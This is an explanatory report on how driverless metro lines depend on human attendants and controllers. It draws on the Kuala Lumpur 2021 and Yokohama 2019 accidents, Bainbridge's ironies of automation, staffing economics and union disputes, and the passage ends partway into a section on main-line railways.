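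Control computers need the same protection. On 16 September 2025, a component failed in a power unit at Singapore's Eunos station that was supposed to keep the signalling running without interruption. The failure disrupted trains along a six-station stretch of the line. In Vancouver, too, the switch that caused the shutdown was on the panel that distributed the backup power.

**Restarting trains together** saves the most staff time of these remedies, because the work hardly depends on the number of trains. The Circle Line's 17 trains began moving after five minutes, while SkyTrain's nearly 60 trains took four hours once the computers were working. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the Circle Line lost contact with one train and SkyTrain with all of them. But the slow part in Vancouver was re-entering the trains one by one, which an automatic restart would make unnecessary.

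Some faults require staff to drive the trains. The day before the Circle Line event, a broken electronic card on the North East Line meant staff had to drive every train by hand. On 17 September 2025, the central signalling servers of the Thomson-East Coast Line failed, and staff drove the trains manually while the servers restarted. In both cases the operator needed a qualified person for each train, so fewer trains could run than usual.

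The batteries that the taskforce wants on new trains would let them reach a station after a power failure, so passengers could get off normally and a mass evacuation would be avoided. They would have helped on the Sengkang-Punggol line, provided the signalling still worked. They would have made no difference in Vancouver on 17 July, when the trains had power and lacked only permission to move. Singapore has published no case of several trains using batteries to clear a line, so the benefit is still only what engineers expect.

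The 18 km/h bypass of the protection system is also of limited use when many trains have stopped. Controllers would have to keep the trains apart themselves, and the safest way is to move one at a time, as SkyTrain did.

Passengers who know what is happening may wait longer for help, giving attendants time to reach more trains. The Land Transport Authority's *LTA and Public Transport Operators Enhance Rail Service Recovery* (2026) describes a pilot in which passengers can scan codes inside trains for live updates. McNeil warned that people soon tire of the same recorded message. Neither he nor the authority measured how much longer informed passengers wait.

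The Singapore government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in February 2026 and will carry them out over several years, partly with money from a S$1 billion fund, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Government to Work with Rail Operators to Implement Recommendations* (2026). Meanwhile, the operators rehearse. The Land Transport Authority's *Joint Exercise by LTA and Public Transport Operators to Ensure Operational Readiness* (2026) describes Exercise Greyhound, held on 24 January 2026, the eleventh since 2012. About 170 people from the authority, the operators, the police and the civil defence force simulated a stalled train in the tunnel between Kovan and Serangoon on the North East Line. To make the exercise harder, the organisers had Serangoon also handling replacement buses for planned works on the Circle Line.

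The authority judged that the operators were well prepared and had trained their staff well, which is encouraging for a single stalled train at a busy interchange. But the authority had just shared a taskforce with the operators, and the exercise took place after midnight, outside passenger hours. It involved only one train, so staff did not have to choose which train to reach first. Nobody was in a hot carriage deciding whether to pull the handle. An exercise with ten trains stopped between stations would test those decisions, and could be run at night with the same number of people.

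## Can the human fallback fail or cause accidents of its own?

Yes. In May 2021, staff in Kuala Lumpur were moving a faulty driverless train by hand when it collided with a train carrying 213 passengers. The fallback can also come too late. In Osaka in 1993 and Yokohama in 2019, the automation went wrong at a terminus, and the train hit the end of the line before anyone could stop it. Nobody died in any of the three accidents, but the Kuala Lumpur and Osaka accidents each injured more than 200 people.

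The two kinds of accident need different fixes. Better procedures might have prevented the Kuala Lumpur collision, but they would have made no difference in Yokohama, where a person on board would have had about five seconds to act and the control centre had no warning.

### Kuala Lumpur: a recovery in the wrong direction

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. At about 6.42 pm on 24 May 2021, the main on-board computer of Train 40 stopped working and a standby took over, according to the car-news site WapCar. The control centre had the passengers get off and began sending the empty train back to the depot remotely. At about 8.13 the standby failed too, so a staff member, whom the railway calls a hostler, had to drive the train.

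The public account of what followed comes from Wee Ka Siong, then Malaysia's transport minister, who presented the findings of a nine-member investigation committee. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the hostler was supposed to drive Train 40 south, towards the depot, so that staff could reset both computers and return it to automatic running, but the train went north. The control centre had been holding Train 81 at KLCC, the next station north, for about ten minutes. It then cleared Train 81 to leave, and the two trains collided in the tunnel at 8.33 pm.

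The hostler evidently believed that the train was heading south. The controllers let Train 81 go without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back in automatic mode, so they apparently believed that the recovery was over or nearly over. Both beliefs would have been easy to check. Hostlers should regularly report their track section number, and this one did not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021). Two successive numbers would probably have shown a controller that the train was going the wrong way.

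Normally the protection system would have kept the trains apart whatever the staff believed. But Train 40 had lost both of the computers that link it to that system, so it presumably had no automatic protection. Instead, the controllers were using a "manual route reservation", a hold that they set and lift by hand. They lifted it too early, according to Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2021), a blog that reposts Malaysian news. After that, the trains would stay apart only if the hostler was right about which way he was going.

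Engineers call part of this problem mode confusion, in which someone does the right thing for the mode they think a machine is in while it is in another. Releasing Train 81 would have been safe if Train 40 had been running automatically, because the protection system would have kept the two apart. But Train 40 was under manual control, which made the command dangerous, and nothing about the command would have reminded the controller of the difference.

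The collision seriously injured more than 60 of the 213 passengers, and six went into intensive care, according to Malay Mail. Wikipedia's *2021 Kelana Jaya LRT collision* gives 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, which would mean everyone on board was hurt. The two counts may date from different days or use different definitions of a serious injury.

#### Who was at fault

The day after the crash, Wee blamed the negligence of the person driving Train 40, The Nation Thailand's *LRT train mishap* (2021) reported. By June the committee had also found fault with the control centre, communication and the written procedures for drivers, according to The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* (2021).

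The change matters for prevention because replacing or retraining one driver would not stop another from making the same mistake. The procedures let a train travel the wrong way through a tunnel without anybody noticing. Drivers have few clues about direction in a tunnel, particularly when they have just boarded a train that can run equally well either way.

The committee made 23 recommendations to improve the system. Its full report was not public in June 2021, and Chung Yi Fan, a former aide to the previous transport minister, called for its release. He particularly wanted the transcript of the conversation between the hostler and the control centre, according to Malaysians Must Know the Truth. That transcript would be the most useful document for other operators, because it would show whether the controllers misheard something, made an assumption or never asked.

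#### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

Metro operators normally answer worries about manual driving by pointing out that the automatic protection stays on. The evidence for this is good when only the driving software has failed. In February 2025, staff drove Singapore's North East Line trains by hand and kept passengers moving for almost two hours. In Kuala Lumpur, though, the link to the protection system had failed. The safeguard is therefore weakest in some of the cases where staff must drive.

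The second safeguard is a speed limit, which lets the driver stop before hitting anything stationary on the track. It does not slow a train coming the other way, which at 60 km/h needs about 140 metres to stop when braking at one metre per second squared. The only reliable protection against a head-on collision is to hold the other train where it is.

Controllers therefore need strong evidence before lifting a hold of this kind, ideally from a source other than the person driving the train. The re-entry point was near Dang Wangi station, so someone on the platform there might have been able to tell the control centre that no train had arrived. Such a check takes time, and ten minutes is already enough to delay several trains at peak times, so controllers will feel some pressure to skip it.

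### Yokohama: eight seconds in reverse

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama runs small rubber-tyred trains over 10.8 kilometres. On 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers was due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus at 8.15 pm. It set off backwards and hit the buffer at the end of the track at about 25 km/h.

Seventeen passengers were hurt, 12 of them seriously, which in Japan means they needed more than 30 days of treatment. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) gives these figures and explains how a single broken wire caused the train's checks to fail.

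At a terminus, trackside equipment signals which way the train should go next. The train passes this signal to its motors through a separate wire for each direction. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel rail in the car body, probably since the train was built in 2013, and vibration wore through its insulation. The wire broke about an hour before the accident, during an outbound trip.

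Nobody noticed the fault, because the motor controller was designed to keep the last direction it had been given. With no signal on either wire, it stayed in outbound and the train finished its trip. The next trip was inbound and used the other wire, which worked. At Shin-Sugita the train had to switch to outbound again, but the signal never reached the motors, so they kept the inbound direction and drove the train towards the buffer.

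The train checked its direction before leaving, but the on-board equipment read it from a different wire, the one that selects the leading driving desk, and that wire was intact. The on-board equipment reported "outbound", which matched the instruction, and the trackside equipment gave permission to go. No function on the train could detect this kind of backward movement.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
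| 20:14:41 | Train reports that its direction is now outbound |
| 20:14:55 | Command to depart |
| 20:14:57 | Train starts moving the wrong way |
| 20:15:05 | Speed reaches 25 km/h; collision; emergency brake |
| 20:15:06 | Train has stopped |
| 20:17 | Control centre tells the station to arrange an ambulance |
| 20:18 | Station staff board the train |
| 20:30 | Ambulance crew arrives |
| 20:56 | Crew has taken out the last injured passenger |

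Control centre staff received no alarm before the train departed and learned of the problem when the emergency brake came on. A passenger then used the call button to report that the train had gone backwards. Station staff reached the passengers within about three minutes, much faster than Copenhagen's ten-minute target, but only because the train was at a staffed station. Even there, too few people were available to keep track of the injured, and the company later printed contact cards for passengers to take away.

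#### Could a driver have stopped it?

Almost certainly. A railway journalist quoted by grape Japan said that a driver would have noticed at once and stopped the train, and the figures support him. The train took eight seconds to reach 25 km/h, so it accelerated at about 0.87 metres per second squared. If someone on board had braked after *t* seconds, at one metre per second squared, the train would have travelled in total

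½ × 0.87 × t² + (0.87 × t)² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.81 × t² metres.

After a three-second delay, this comes to about seven metres. The buffer was about 25 metres away, so a driver could have waited more than five seconds and still avoided hitting it. A controller would have had the same five seconds, but would have needed to be watching that train on the right screen already. An attendant ten minutes away could not have prevented the collision.

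The investigators concluded that the designers had put the motor controller with the memory function into an unattended train without sufficiently studying the effect of having no driver. The controller came from ordinary railway vehicles, where a driver is there to pull the brake if the train moves the wrong way. The investigators also found that the operator, the vehicle builder and the equipment manufacturer had not properly agreed what each part was supposed to do, and that it was unclear who was in charge of fitting the whole system together.

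This flaw was specific to one design. Japan's other operators of automated lines checked their systems and found that a train with the same broken wire would not move, according to transport ministry papers (2019).

### How staff kept the lines running afterwards

Yokohama's trains ran again less than three days after the accident, with drivers. According to the ministry's papers, they ran from 4 June with automatic train protection active but automatic driving switched off. The company restarted automatic driving on 31 August with safety staff on board. Unattended service resumed on 6 September, 97 days after the accident, with extra staff watching the platforms at both ends of the line.

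The Japan Times (2019) reported that in June the company could run only about 60% of its usual number of trains and made them accelerate more gently. This was a large cut in service, but replacement buses could not carry all the passengers for long. The company could run these trains only because it had enough people who could drive them. A railway whose staff had lost those skills would have had no trains until the investigators and engineers were finished.

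The ministry also told the six other operators to watch their trains closely at turn-back stations. Some posted staff on the platforms to cover the gap in the automation. After two weeks the operators had shown that a broken wire could not cause a reversal on their lines, so they could withdraw the platform staff. They kept up the extra monitoring from their control centres until 19 July, when they had ruled out other causes.

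Before returning to unattended running, the Yokohama company made four changes:

- A train cannot depart unless one of the two direction wires is live, and the direction it reports now comes from those wires.
- The motors will not drive without a direction signal.
- The emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both wires are dead.
- The company removed a device that let trains back up automatically after overshooting a platform, and staff now correct such stops by hand.

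The last change gave people slightly more to do. The device could have sent a train the wrong way if it malfunctioned, so the company went back to having people carry out an awkward but rare train movement. This seems sensible, provided that the people called out to do it stay in practice.

Osaka took much longer to trust its trains again after an accident in 1993. Its New Tram, an early automated line on rubber tyres, had begun running unattended in October 1991. On 5 October 1993 a train failed to stop at the Suminoekoen terminus and ran into the structure at the end of the line, according to Japan Trains. More than 200 passengers were injured. In interim findings the following month, the transport ministry blamed a bad connection in a relay circuit, which had prevented the braking command from getting through.

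| | Osaka New Tram | Yokohama Seaside Line |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 5 October 1993 | 1 June 2019 |
| Passengers injured | More than 200 | 17 |
| What did not get through | Braking command | Direction command |
| Trains running again, with staff driving or on board | 19 November 1993 | 4 June 2019 |
| Unattended again | 20 February 2000 | 6 September 2019 |

Osaka kept staff on its trains for more than six years, and Yokohama for about three months. Osaka's repair itself is unlikely to have taken six years. One reason for the difference may be that Yokohama's investigators found the broken wire within days and could reproduce the fault, and other operators already had a design that was known to work. Osaka was also a pioneer, with fewer lines to compare itself with, and had more than ten times as many injured passengers as Yokohama.

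In both accidents, a command never reached the equipment that should have carried it out. Trains fail safely only if such equipment stops them when a command is missing. Osaka's brakes and Yokohama's motors did not do this, and nobody in a control room could have compensated in time.

### The Paris train that missed three stations

On a Tuesday evening in September 2019, a train on Paris's driverless Line 1 ran through Concorde, Champs-Élysées and Franklin D. Roosevelt stations without stopping. Passengers wrote that they had nearly hit the train ahead. RATP, the operator, blamed a "technical incident" and said the train had stopped in line with safety procedures and nobody had been in danger, according to Modern Ghana.

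It is not clear what mode the train was in. In its quoted statement, RATP did not specify the mode or mention anyone driving. The union Solidaires RATP argued that only an employee on board, able to stop the train and drive it by hand, could keep passengers safe. This suggests that the train was running automatically with no staff on it, but the union opposed driverless lines and was not giving a technical account.

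RATP's claim is plausible if the train was in automatic mode. The driving software handles platform stops, so a train can miss three stations without breaking the protection system's limits on speed and spacing. Passengers in the front car could not have known this. The distance to the train ahead would settle the question, and RATP's records should contain it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper that is still the usual starting point for this subject. It dealt mainly with process plants and aircraft, and argued that automation makes the work left to humans harder.

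Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. Those people must watch the system and take over when it fails. They are bad at watching, since even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The computer also makes decisions too quickly for anyone to check.

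Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use, and someone who has not been controlling a process does not know exactly what state it is in. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what was happening. Takeovers usually happen when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than normal operation. The most reliable systems, where people are needed least often, may need the most spending on training.

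The metro evidence supports some of these steps better than others, and it supports the claim about leftover tasks well. The Japanese ministry's papers list the standard tasks that train crews perform on ordinary city railways. Five concern normal running and 24 concern abnormal events, such as a power cut during a journey, failed brakes, overshooting a platform or moving backwards. Once software has taken over normal running, handling abnormal events is most of what remains for people.

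Yokohama fits her point about speed, since nobody in a control centre could check every departure within a few seconds. Three people were monitoring the line, according to Myanmar Digital News, and they reportedly noticed nothing until the collision triggered the emergency stop. This does not show that they were inattentive. The system was reporting the correct direction and no alarm had sounded, so even perfect attention to the status display would not have revealed the problem.

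Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late. The Yokohama accident closely fits this warning. The motor controller's memory let the train finish one trip with a broken wire, and the following trip did not need the wire. If the train had stopped when the wire broke, some passengers would have been delayed but nobody would have been hurt.

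Too many alarms can mislead controllers as badly as too few. Vancouver sends an attendant to check every track alarm, which guards against controllers ignoring them. When many trains stop together, every train sends alarms at once, and the one that identifies the cause may look like all the others. None of the cases here shows that a flood of alarms caused an accident, so on metros the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

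There is stronger evidence that controllers lose track of what state the trains are in. This happened in Kuala Lumpur, and also in Vancouver in 2014, when staff stopped trains that they wrongly thought had already stopped. In both cases the control centre was missing its usual information and acted on a reasonable guess.

### How often does an attendant actually drive?

The argument about fading skills is easy to put into numbers. Take Copenhagen's 34 trains and 90 stewards in 2014, and assume the French upper limit of 1.2 takeovers per train per year:

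34 × 1.2 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.45 takeovers per steward per year.

The average steward would drive a failed train about once every two years. The estimate for Paris's Line 14, which has about 16 trains and 45 supervisors, is almost the same. Some stewards could work for several years without a real takeover, and hiring more stewards to shorten response times would give each of them even less practice.

Real breakdowns therefore cannot keep attendants competent, and operators have to provide driving practice separately. If each of the 90 stewards drove for an hour a month, they would practise for 1,080 hours a year, against fewer than 14 hours of real takeovers at 20 minutes each. That much practice would still take less than one full-time employee's annual hours, so a line has little excuse for skipping it.

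The obvious way for staff to practise would be to drive ordinary trains regularly with the protection system on. Yokohama ran its line this way every day for almost three months, though with fewer trains. A line could limit the disruption by scheduling practice in quiet hours, or on the slow inspection trains that check the track after a long closure. This practice wouldn't teach staff to drive without protection, as the Kuala Lumpur hostler apparently had to.

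Simulators can safely cover that situation, and they can present faults that a steward may never see in service. Bainbridge accepted their value but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Yokohama's broken wire was such a fault. She thought operators should learn general strategies for these cases instead of fixed responses. On a metro, the most useful strategy may be to keep every other train away from one whose location or direction is in doubt.

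There is little direct evidence on how much this training helps. Metro operators do not appear to publish how well attendants drive after a year without practice, or how many make mistakes in drills. Studies of drivers on GoA2 lines are only a partial substitute, because those drivers still sit at the front of a moving train all day and know where they are.

The Kuala Lumpur case also suggests that practising the driving alone would miss the main danger. The hostler evidently drove the train without difficulty, but communication with the control centre failed over where the train was, which way it was going and whether the recovery had finished. Attendants and controllers would have to rehearse that communication together, over the radio, with the controller unable to see the train. The drill could include a driver who gives a wrong position, to test whether the controller notices before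 releasing the next train.

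## Why did metros remove the driver but keep the people?

Metros removed the driver mainly because the number of drivers on shift limited how many trains a line could run. They kept staff near the trains because someone still has to free a jammed door or lead passengers through a tunnel, and one attendant can cover several kilometres of line. Public confidence and drivers' jobs also influenced the arrangement, but neither is enough to explain why it has lasted.

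### One driver for every train

The number of drivers a metro needs depends on how many trains it runs, while the number of attendants depends mostly on how long the line is. Copenhagen and Paris have six to ten employees per position, so at that ratio one more train running all day would take six to ten more drivers. A driverless line can add the train without hiring anyone, because the patrol sections stay the same length and, at the French rate, the extra train needs a manual takeover at most about once a year.

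Torben Johansen, technical director of the company that built Copenhagen's metro, gave Davis (2007) this reason for driverless trains in *Copenhagen's Metro*: "We can easily put one more train on the system." He also thought that depending on drivers would cost more and carry a higher risk of problems.

Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *The Benefits of Automation* (2020), a paper by advisers to Dublin's planned metro, argues that once trains come at least every ten minutes, passengers stop consulting the timetable, and its main remaining use is to organise drivers' shifts, meals and rest breaks. A driverless metro can promise a minimum service and adjust the rest during the day. The paper gives the example of an imaginary Friday when Ireland play Wales at rugby. Fog delays the visiting fans' flights and the match goes into extra time, and each time the control centre reschedules the extra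 trains to match the crowds.

The advisers were arguing for a choice Dublin had already made, and some of the benefits they list need less than full automation. They say Dublin's target of 30 trains an hour requires automatic driving, but a driver could still sit in the cab. The number of trains also limits flexibility. According to its director, Dunant, Line 14 in Paris could have run trains 85 seconds apart in 2008. It kept to 100 seconds because demand did not justify more frequent service and it had too few trains.

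The best figures on savings come from Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, the Imperial College London study of 23 lines. They concluded that unattended running could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages depended on whether the remaining staff earned more. If a line cuts its staff by 30%, the saving disappears once average pay rises by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). After a 70% cut, pay would have to more than triple to cancel the saving.

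Seven metros reported that lines capable of unattended running cost more to build, and two estimated a rate of return of 10% to 15%. Automated lines ran up to 42 trains an hour and seemed more reliable, though the reliability data were limited. The metros supplied the information themselves, and two estimates of the rate of return are too few to generalise from. The range for staff cuts is more useful, partly because nearly a third of the staff remain even at its upper end.

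The control system makes up roughly 1% of the cost of a new line. Dunant said that tunnels and stations cost about ten times as much as the trains, which cost about ten times as much as the control system. Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014), of the railway consultancy DB International, estimated in *Automated Metros* that the control system for an unattended line costs about 15% more than one for a line where trains drive automatically but still carry drivers. That adds less than 0.2% to the total, not counting platform doors, cameras and radio links.

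These savings give operators a strong reason to take staff off the trains but a much weaker one to dismiss the attendants. McNeil's estimates for Vancouver support this, since putting staff on every train would have cost about 20 times as much as the extra roving staff he recommended.

### What Helsinki's drivers did besides driving

Attendants are useful partly because drivers did more than drive. In *Hidden roles of the train driver*, Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011) studied drivers' work on Helsinki's metro to find out what the metro would lose through full automation, which the city planned for 2014.

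They used Core-Task Analysis, which starts from what a job is supposed to achieve and works out what this demands of the worker. They first interviewed 12 drivers and traffic controllers, then rode in the cab with four drivers, who each drove the whole route in silence before answering questions. Finally, they held a workshop. In his doctoral thesis, *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), Karvonen explains that the participants commented freely on videos and pictures of their work, which helped bring out things they did without thinking.

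The drivers had four main tasks: operating the train, looking after passengers, watching events outside and dealing with exceptional situations. On entering a station, they could tell at a glance if something was wrong on the platform. The doors did not reopen once the gap was under ten centimetres, so drivers checked the mirror for trapped wrists and ankles. They knew how the train behaved on snow or freshly greased rails. Newer trains gave false alarms at certain points on the line, and drivers recognised them by their location. At shift changes, they told each other about faults and traffic.

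The researchers also obtained the operator's incident log for 2006 to 2010. The table below gives the five-year totals. Its last column is based on practice on driverless lines elsewhere, not on the study.

| Incident | Number in five years | What the driver did | Who could do it on a driverless line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency handle pulled | 621 | Checked the track and acknowledged the alarm | Controller with camera and voice link |
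| Door fault | 269 | Called maintenance, fixed the door if possible | Attendant or technician at the train |
| Person on the track | 205 | Stopped if necessary, told the controller | Platform doors and sensors, then controller |
| Signalling, points or remote-control fault | 162 | Nothing | Controller and technicians, as before |
| Train would not move, or brakes stuck | 125 | Called maintenance | Controller if a reset works, otherwise staff at the train |
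| Passenger holding a door | 87 | Made an announcement | Controller |
| Passenger casualty or seizure | 58 | Called for help | Controller, with an attendant at the platform |

Passengers caused 971 of the 1,527 incidents, or 64%. About 90% of the handle alarms came from mischief or from children who did not know what the handle was for. Controllers could deal with many of these cases if they had a good picture and could talk to the passengers.

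Faults in the trains accounted for 394 incidents, or 26%, which is about three every two weeks. Many of these would need someone at the train. On these figures, a control centre could take over most, but not all, of the incidents that drivers dealt with.

The log probably understates the drivers' contribution. It left out many minor incidents, and a driver who noticed a hazard early enough to prevent an incident may have left no record.

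Later events elsewhere support some of Karvonen and colleagues' warnings. They thought that controllers would struggle to recognise false alarms without a driver's knowledge of the place, and in Vancouver controllers had to send an attendant to check every track alarm. The researchers also warned that help would be slow to reach a train in a tunnel, and in Paris in 2018 passengers left stopped trains before staff reached them.

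The drivers also doubted that passengers would report problems clearly, or report small ones at all. Passengers do call Lille's control room often enough to keep it busy, but that doesn't show how useful their calls are.

Part of the predicted loss came from the design of Helsinki's planned system. Because of the harsh weather, it had no sensors to detect people or objects on the track, so an unattended train would have hit whatever was there. Removing the driver causes a smaller loss on a line that has such sensors.

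Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the study has other weaknesses. The transport company chose the participants, only four drivers took part in the observations, and people whose profession was about to disappear had reason to stress its value. The researchers did not conclude that driverless metros are less safe, because metro accidents are too rare to show whether they are.

A driver's judgement can also make a service worse. Helsinki's drivers shortened station stops when they were late, but Dunant said drivers are sometimes tempted to hold the doors for a running passenger, which delays every train behind. Both presumably happen. Automatic doors prevent that delay, but they also take away the driver's ability to shorten a stop when the train is late.

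### Someone within reach

Operators can't leave all the remaining work to the control centre because of safety rules. Under British health and safety regulations, an operator planning automatic driving must first carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. The Office of Rail and Road wants the operator to consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone provides each basic function of train operation. The resulting railway must be at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers.

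The regulator does not set the number of attendants. An operator may replace a person with equipment if it can show that passengers are at least as safe, which is easier for some jobs than others. Platform doors protect passengers better than a driver who sees someone fall in front of the train, but no equipment in ordinary use can carry a passenger out of a tunnel or restore order in a frightened crowd.

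Matching what a driver could do isn't always hard. A Line 14 train can carry 722 passengers, and a driver would have been one person at the front, though already on board when a problem began.

Klemenz and Norrenbrock argue that staff on board would not make the system itself safer or the trains more available, but could make passengers significantly safer by informing them and organising an evacuation. They give no data for either claim, though the one about passengers fits what happened in Paris and Vancouver. They still recommend placing staff at stations instead of on trains to save money. Most of the lines described here do something similar, which makes their emergency response somewhat slower but their payroll much smaller.

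### The lift without an operator

Some people don't trust a train without a driver. Davis reported that most passengers in Copenhagen were very happy with the metro, but most people who had never used it thought it was unsafe. Johansen changed some people's minds by comparing it to a lift without an operator. The metro also offered free or discounted rides to get people to try it.

Driverless metros resemble lifts in several ways. A lift runs in a closed shaft, does not move until its doors are shut, and can usually stop safely. But lifts without operators still need people. A trapped passenger can press a button to call for help, and a technician comes to open the doors. The comparison therefore also supports keeping a control centre and attendants.

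The comparison with lifts works less well when something goes wrong. A Copenhagen train holds 300 people, and at peak times in 2007 another followed 110 seconds behind. Passengers can also force the doors and walk out beside the tracks. People in a stuck lift usually have to wait, so a lift company can take longer to arrive than metro staff can.

Surveys also suggest that people want a sign of human presence. Fraszczyk's *Public perception of driverless trains* reports a survey in which 93% of women and 72% of men thought a driverless train should have a "fake" driver's room. A fake cab would reassure people without making them any safer. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a survey of 519 European passengers that showed strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3, which both keep someone on board.

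People's survey answers may differ from what they do when a train arrives. Copenhagen's metro carried 37 million passengers in 2006. Ridership was heading below its planners' forecast, but Davis attributed this to rising fares and competing buses.

Reassuring passengers may have been one reason Copenhagen first put stewards on its driverless trains, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they still work there. The metro was still recruiting large numbers of stewards in 2018, 16 years after it opened. If they were there mainly for reassurance, the operator could withdraw them once passengers were used to driverless trains.

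### Promotions in Paris, guards in Helsinki

In Paris, RATP also had to persuade its drivers. Line 14 was new, so nobody lost a job when it opened, but drivers across the company could see that their own lines might be automated next. RATP promised to use technical progress for social progress, and the promotions to supervisor were part of that. According to Dunant, the former drivers normally stayed two or three years and then went back to their old lines, where they could tell colleagues what the work was like.

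Line 1 was harder because it already had about 300 drivers. In 2008, before the conversion, Dunant expected it to need about 60 supervisors. Some drivers could take those jobs and the rest could move to other lines. Replacing 300 drivers with 60 supervisors would be an 80% cut, more than the largest in Cohen and colleagues' range, but this comparison leaves out station and maintenance staff.

This solution depended on growth, because a shrinking operator would have had no other jobs for 240 drivers. Dunant pointed out that RATP had grown from about 30,000 employees to 45,000 while abolishing the jobs of bus conductors, ticket punchers and train guards, because its network and services had expanded.

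Unions have doubted that the replacement jobs would last. RMT London Calling, a website of the British transport union RMT, described Helsinki's plan to replace 83 drivers with 130 guards as a warning. The guards would often work in pairs for their own safety and would earn 2,200 euros a month, compared with 2,800 to 3,000 for drivers. The union feared that the guards would be there only to reassure the public, and that managers would dismiss them a few years later.

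The union's own numbers show why that fear was reasonable:

83 drivers × €2,800 to €3,000 = €232,400 to €249,000 a month

130 guards × €2,200 = €286,000 a month.

The wage bill would have been 15% to 23% higher. Managers would have had a strong incentive to cut the guards later unless the extra trains or better service were worth the cost. Helsinki never tested this because the conversion did not go ahead as planned. The city's operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, still trains metro drivers, according to its *Become a driver*.

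Safety is the unions' stronger argument. Someone on board would almost certainly have prevented the Yokohama crash, but so would better equipment, such as the direction checks the company added afterwards. An attendant is more valuable after a train has stopped, when passengers need someone to tell them what to do.

#### The argument in London

The argument in London is mostly about the jobs that remain once software drives the train. The blog post *What is GoA?* (clondoner92, 2026) lists the Victoria, Central, Jubilee and Northern lines among those running at GoA2, where an operator rides in the cab. No Transport for London service runs unattended.

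Keeping a driver in the cab has drawbacks too. Europe's Rail found, in a study of Swedish railways, that drivers who move to GoA2 become monitors and are more exposed to boredom, fatigue and fading skills. Moving the driver into the carriage, as on the Docklands Light Railway, would give that person more active work. The union could keep a job on every train, but the operator would still need one employee for each train in service.

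Going further would require rebuilding much of the Underground. London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* argues that unattended running needs uniform signalling, one train design, simple stations without curves and a way to manage people pushing onto crowded trains. London lacks all of these. Glasgow is better placed because its small Subway has had new signalling, trains, a control centre and platform barriers in one programme, which the Office of Rail and Road says is intended to make unattended running possible.

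The Underground would therefore have to be rebuilt before it could run without drivers, however London's politicians and unions settle their dispute over jobs. The cost of rebuilding also weakens the economic case, since Dunant's low figure for automation applies to new lines or to old ones whose signalling needs replacing anyway.

### Which of the remaining jobs could go?

The attendants' jobs can be sorted by what would happen if nobody came. In a fire or an evacuation, people could be hurt, especially those who cannot walk out alone. Attendants also contribute to safety when they check the track after an obstacle alarm or drive a train whose protection system has failed.

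If nobody came to fix a door or drive a stalled train, the service would at first only be delayed. Passengers would remain safe for a while, but after half an hour some would start to leave the train on their own. This work can therefore become safety work, and an operator that treats it only as a way to keep trains on time may assign too few staff to it.

Stewards rarely have to drive a failed train, and they fill the rest of their time with customer care, such as checking tickets and giving directions. Operators could leave that work to machines or to staff who know nothing about trains, but they would then be paying stewards mainly to wait. If they kept only customer-service staff, nobody could move a failed train.

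Dublin's plan combines the jobs in the same way. Customer service agents would board the first trains at the depot, which would spread them along the line, and watch for anything unusual on the track. In the advisers' account of an imaginary Friday, a passenger faints, and the control centre finds the nearest agent on a train going the other way. The agent is waiting on the platform when the passenger arrives, and the train is delayed by four minutes. Even these advisers, who were promoting full automation, assumed that someone would have to be there.

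No operator appears to have published a case of withdrawing all its roving staff. The closest example is Copenhagen, where the number of stewards per station fell by about 30% between early 2007 and 2014, as the metro grew from 17 stations to 22 with slightly fewer stewards. Its published service scores were above 98.5% in both years. The scores may not have been measured the same way each time, so they show only that a moderate reduction did not obviously damage the service.

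Vancouver's trains had run without drivers for 28 years before the 2014 shutdowns exposed the limits of the system's staffing. An operator that cut attendants could therefore see good results for years before finding out it had cut too many.

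## Does the arrangement hold outside a closed track?

The arrangement holds only partly outside a closed track. On main-line railways, a stopped train is still protected from other trains, but help is much farther away. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, have remote staff and roadside crews much like a metro's, but they run on open roads, where a stopped car can endanger or block other people. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, the fallback behind the city's largest robotaxi fleet failed for several hours.

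### What the metro's fallback rests on

The metro record suggests nine conditions:

1. Controlled surroundings, because a closed track limits what the software has to recognise.
2. A safe state that the machine can nearly always reach, because staff then have time to work out what is wrong.
3. Protection that is independent of the driving software, because a driving fault then causes a delay instead of a collision.
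4. Faults that raise an alarm, because nobody can respond to a fault that the equipment hides, as in Yokohama.
5. Rare interventions, because a few people can then look after many trains.
6. Trained help within a set time, because passengers start letting themselves out after about half an hour.
7. Reliable communications, because controllers and attendants each see only part of what is happening.
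8. Clear authority to restart, because staff who disagree about a train's state can cause a collision, as in Kuala Lumpur.
9. A limit on how many vehicles one fault can stop, because no line has enough attendants for its whole fleet.

Metros don't always meet all nine conditions. Vancouver didn't meet the last one during its 2014 shutdowns, and the train in Kuala Lumpur had lost its automatic protection. But the fence and the signalling largely provide the first three, while the operator has to provide trained staff, radios and rules about who decides.

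### Main-line railways

On a main line, signalling also keeps other trains away from a stopped train, so stopping remains a good safe state. The surroundings are harder to control, because roads cross the tracks, animals and trespassers get onto them, and trains from several companies share them.

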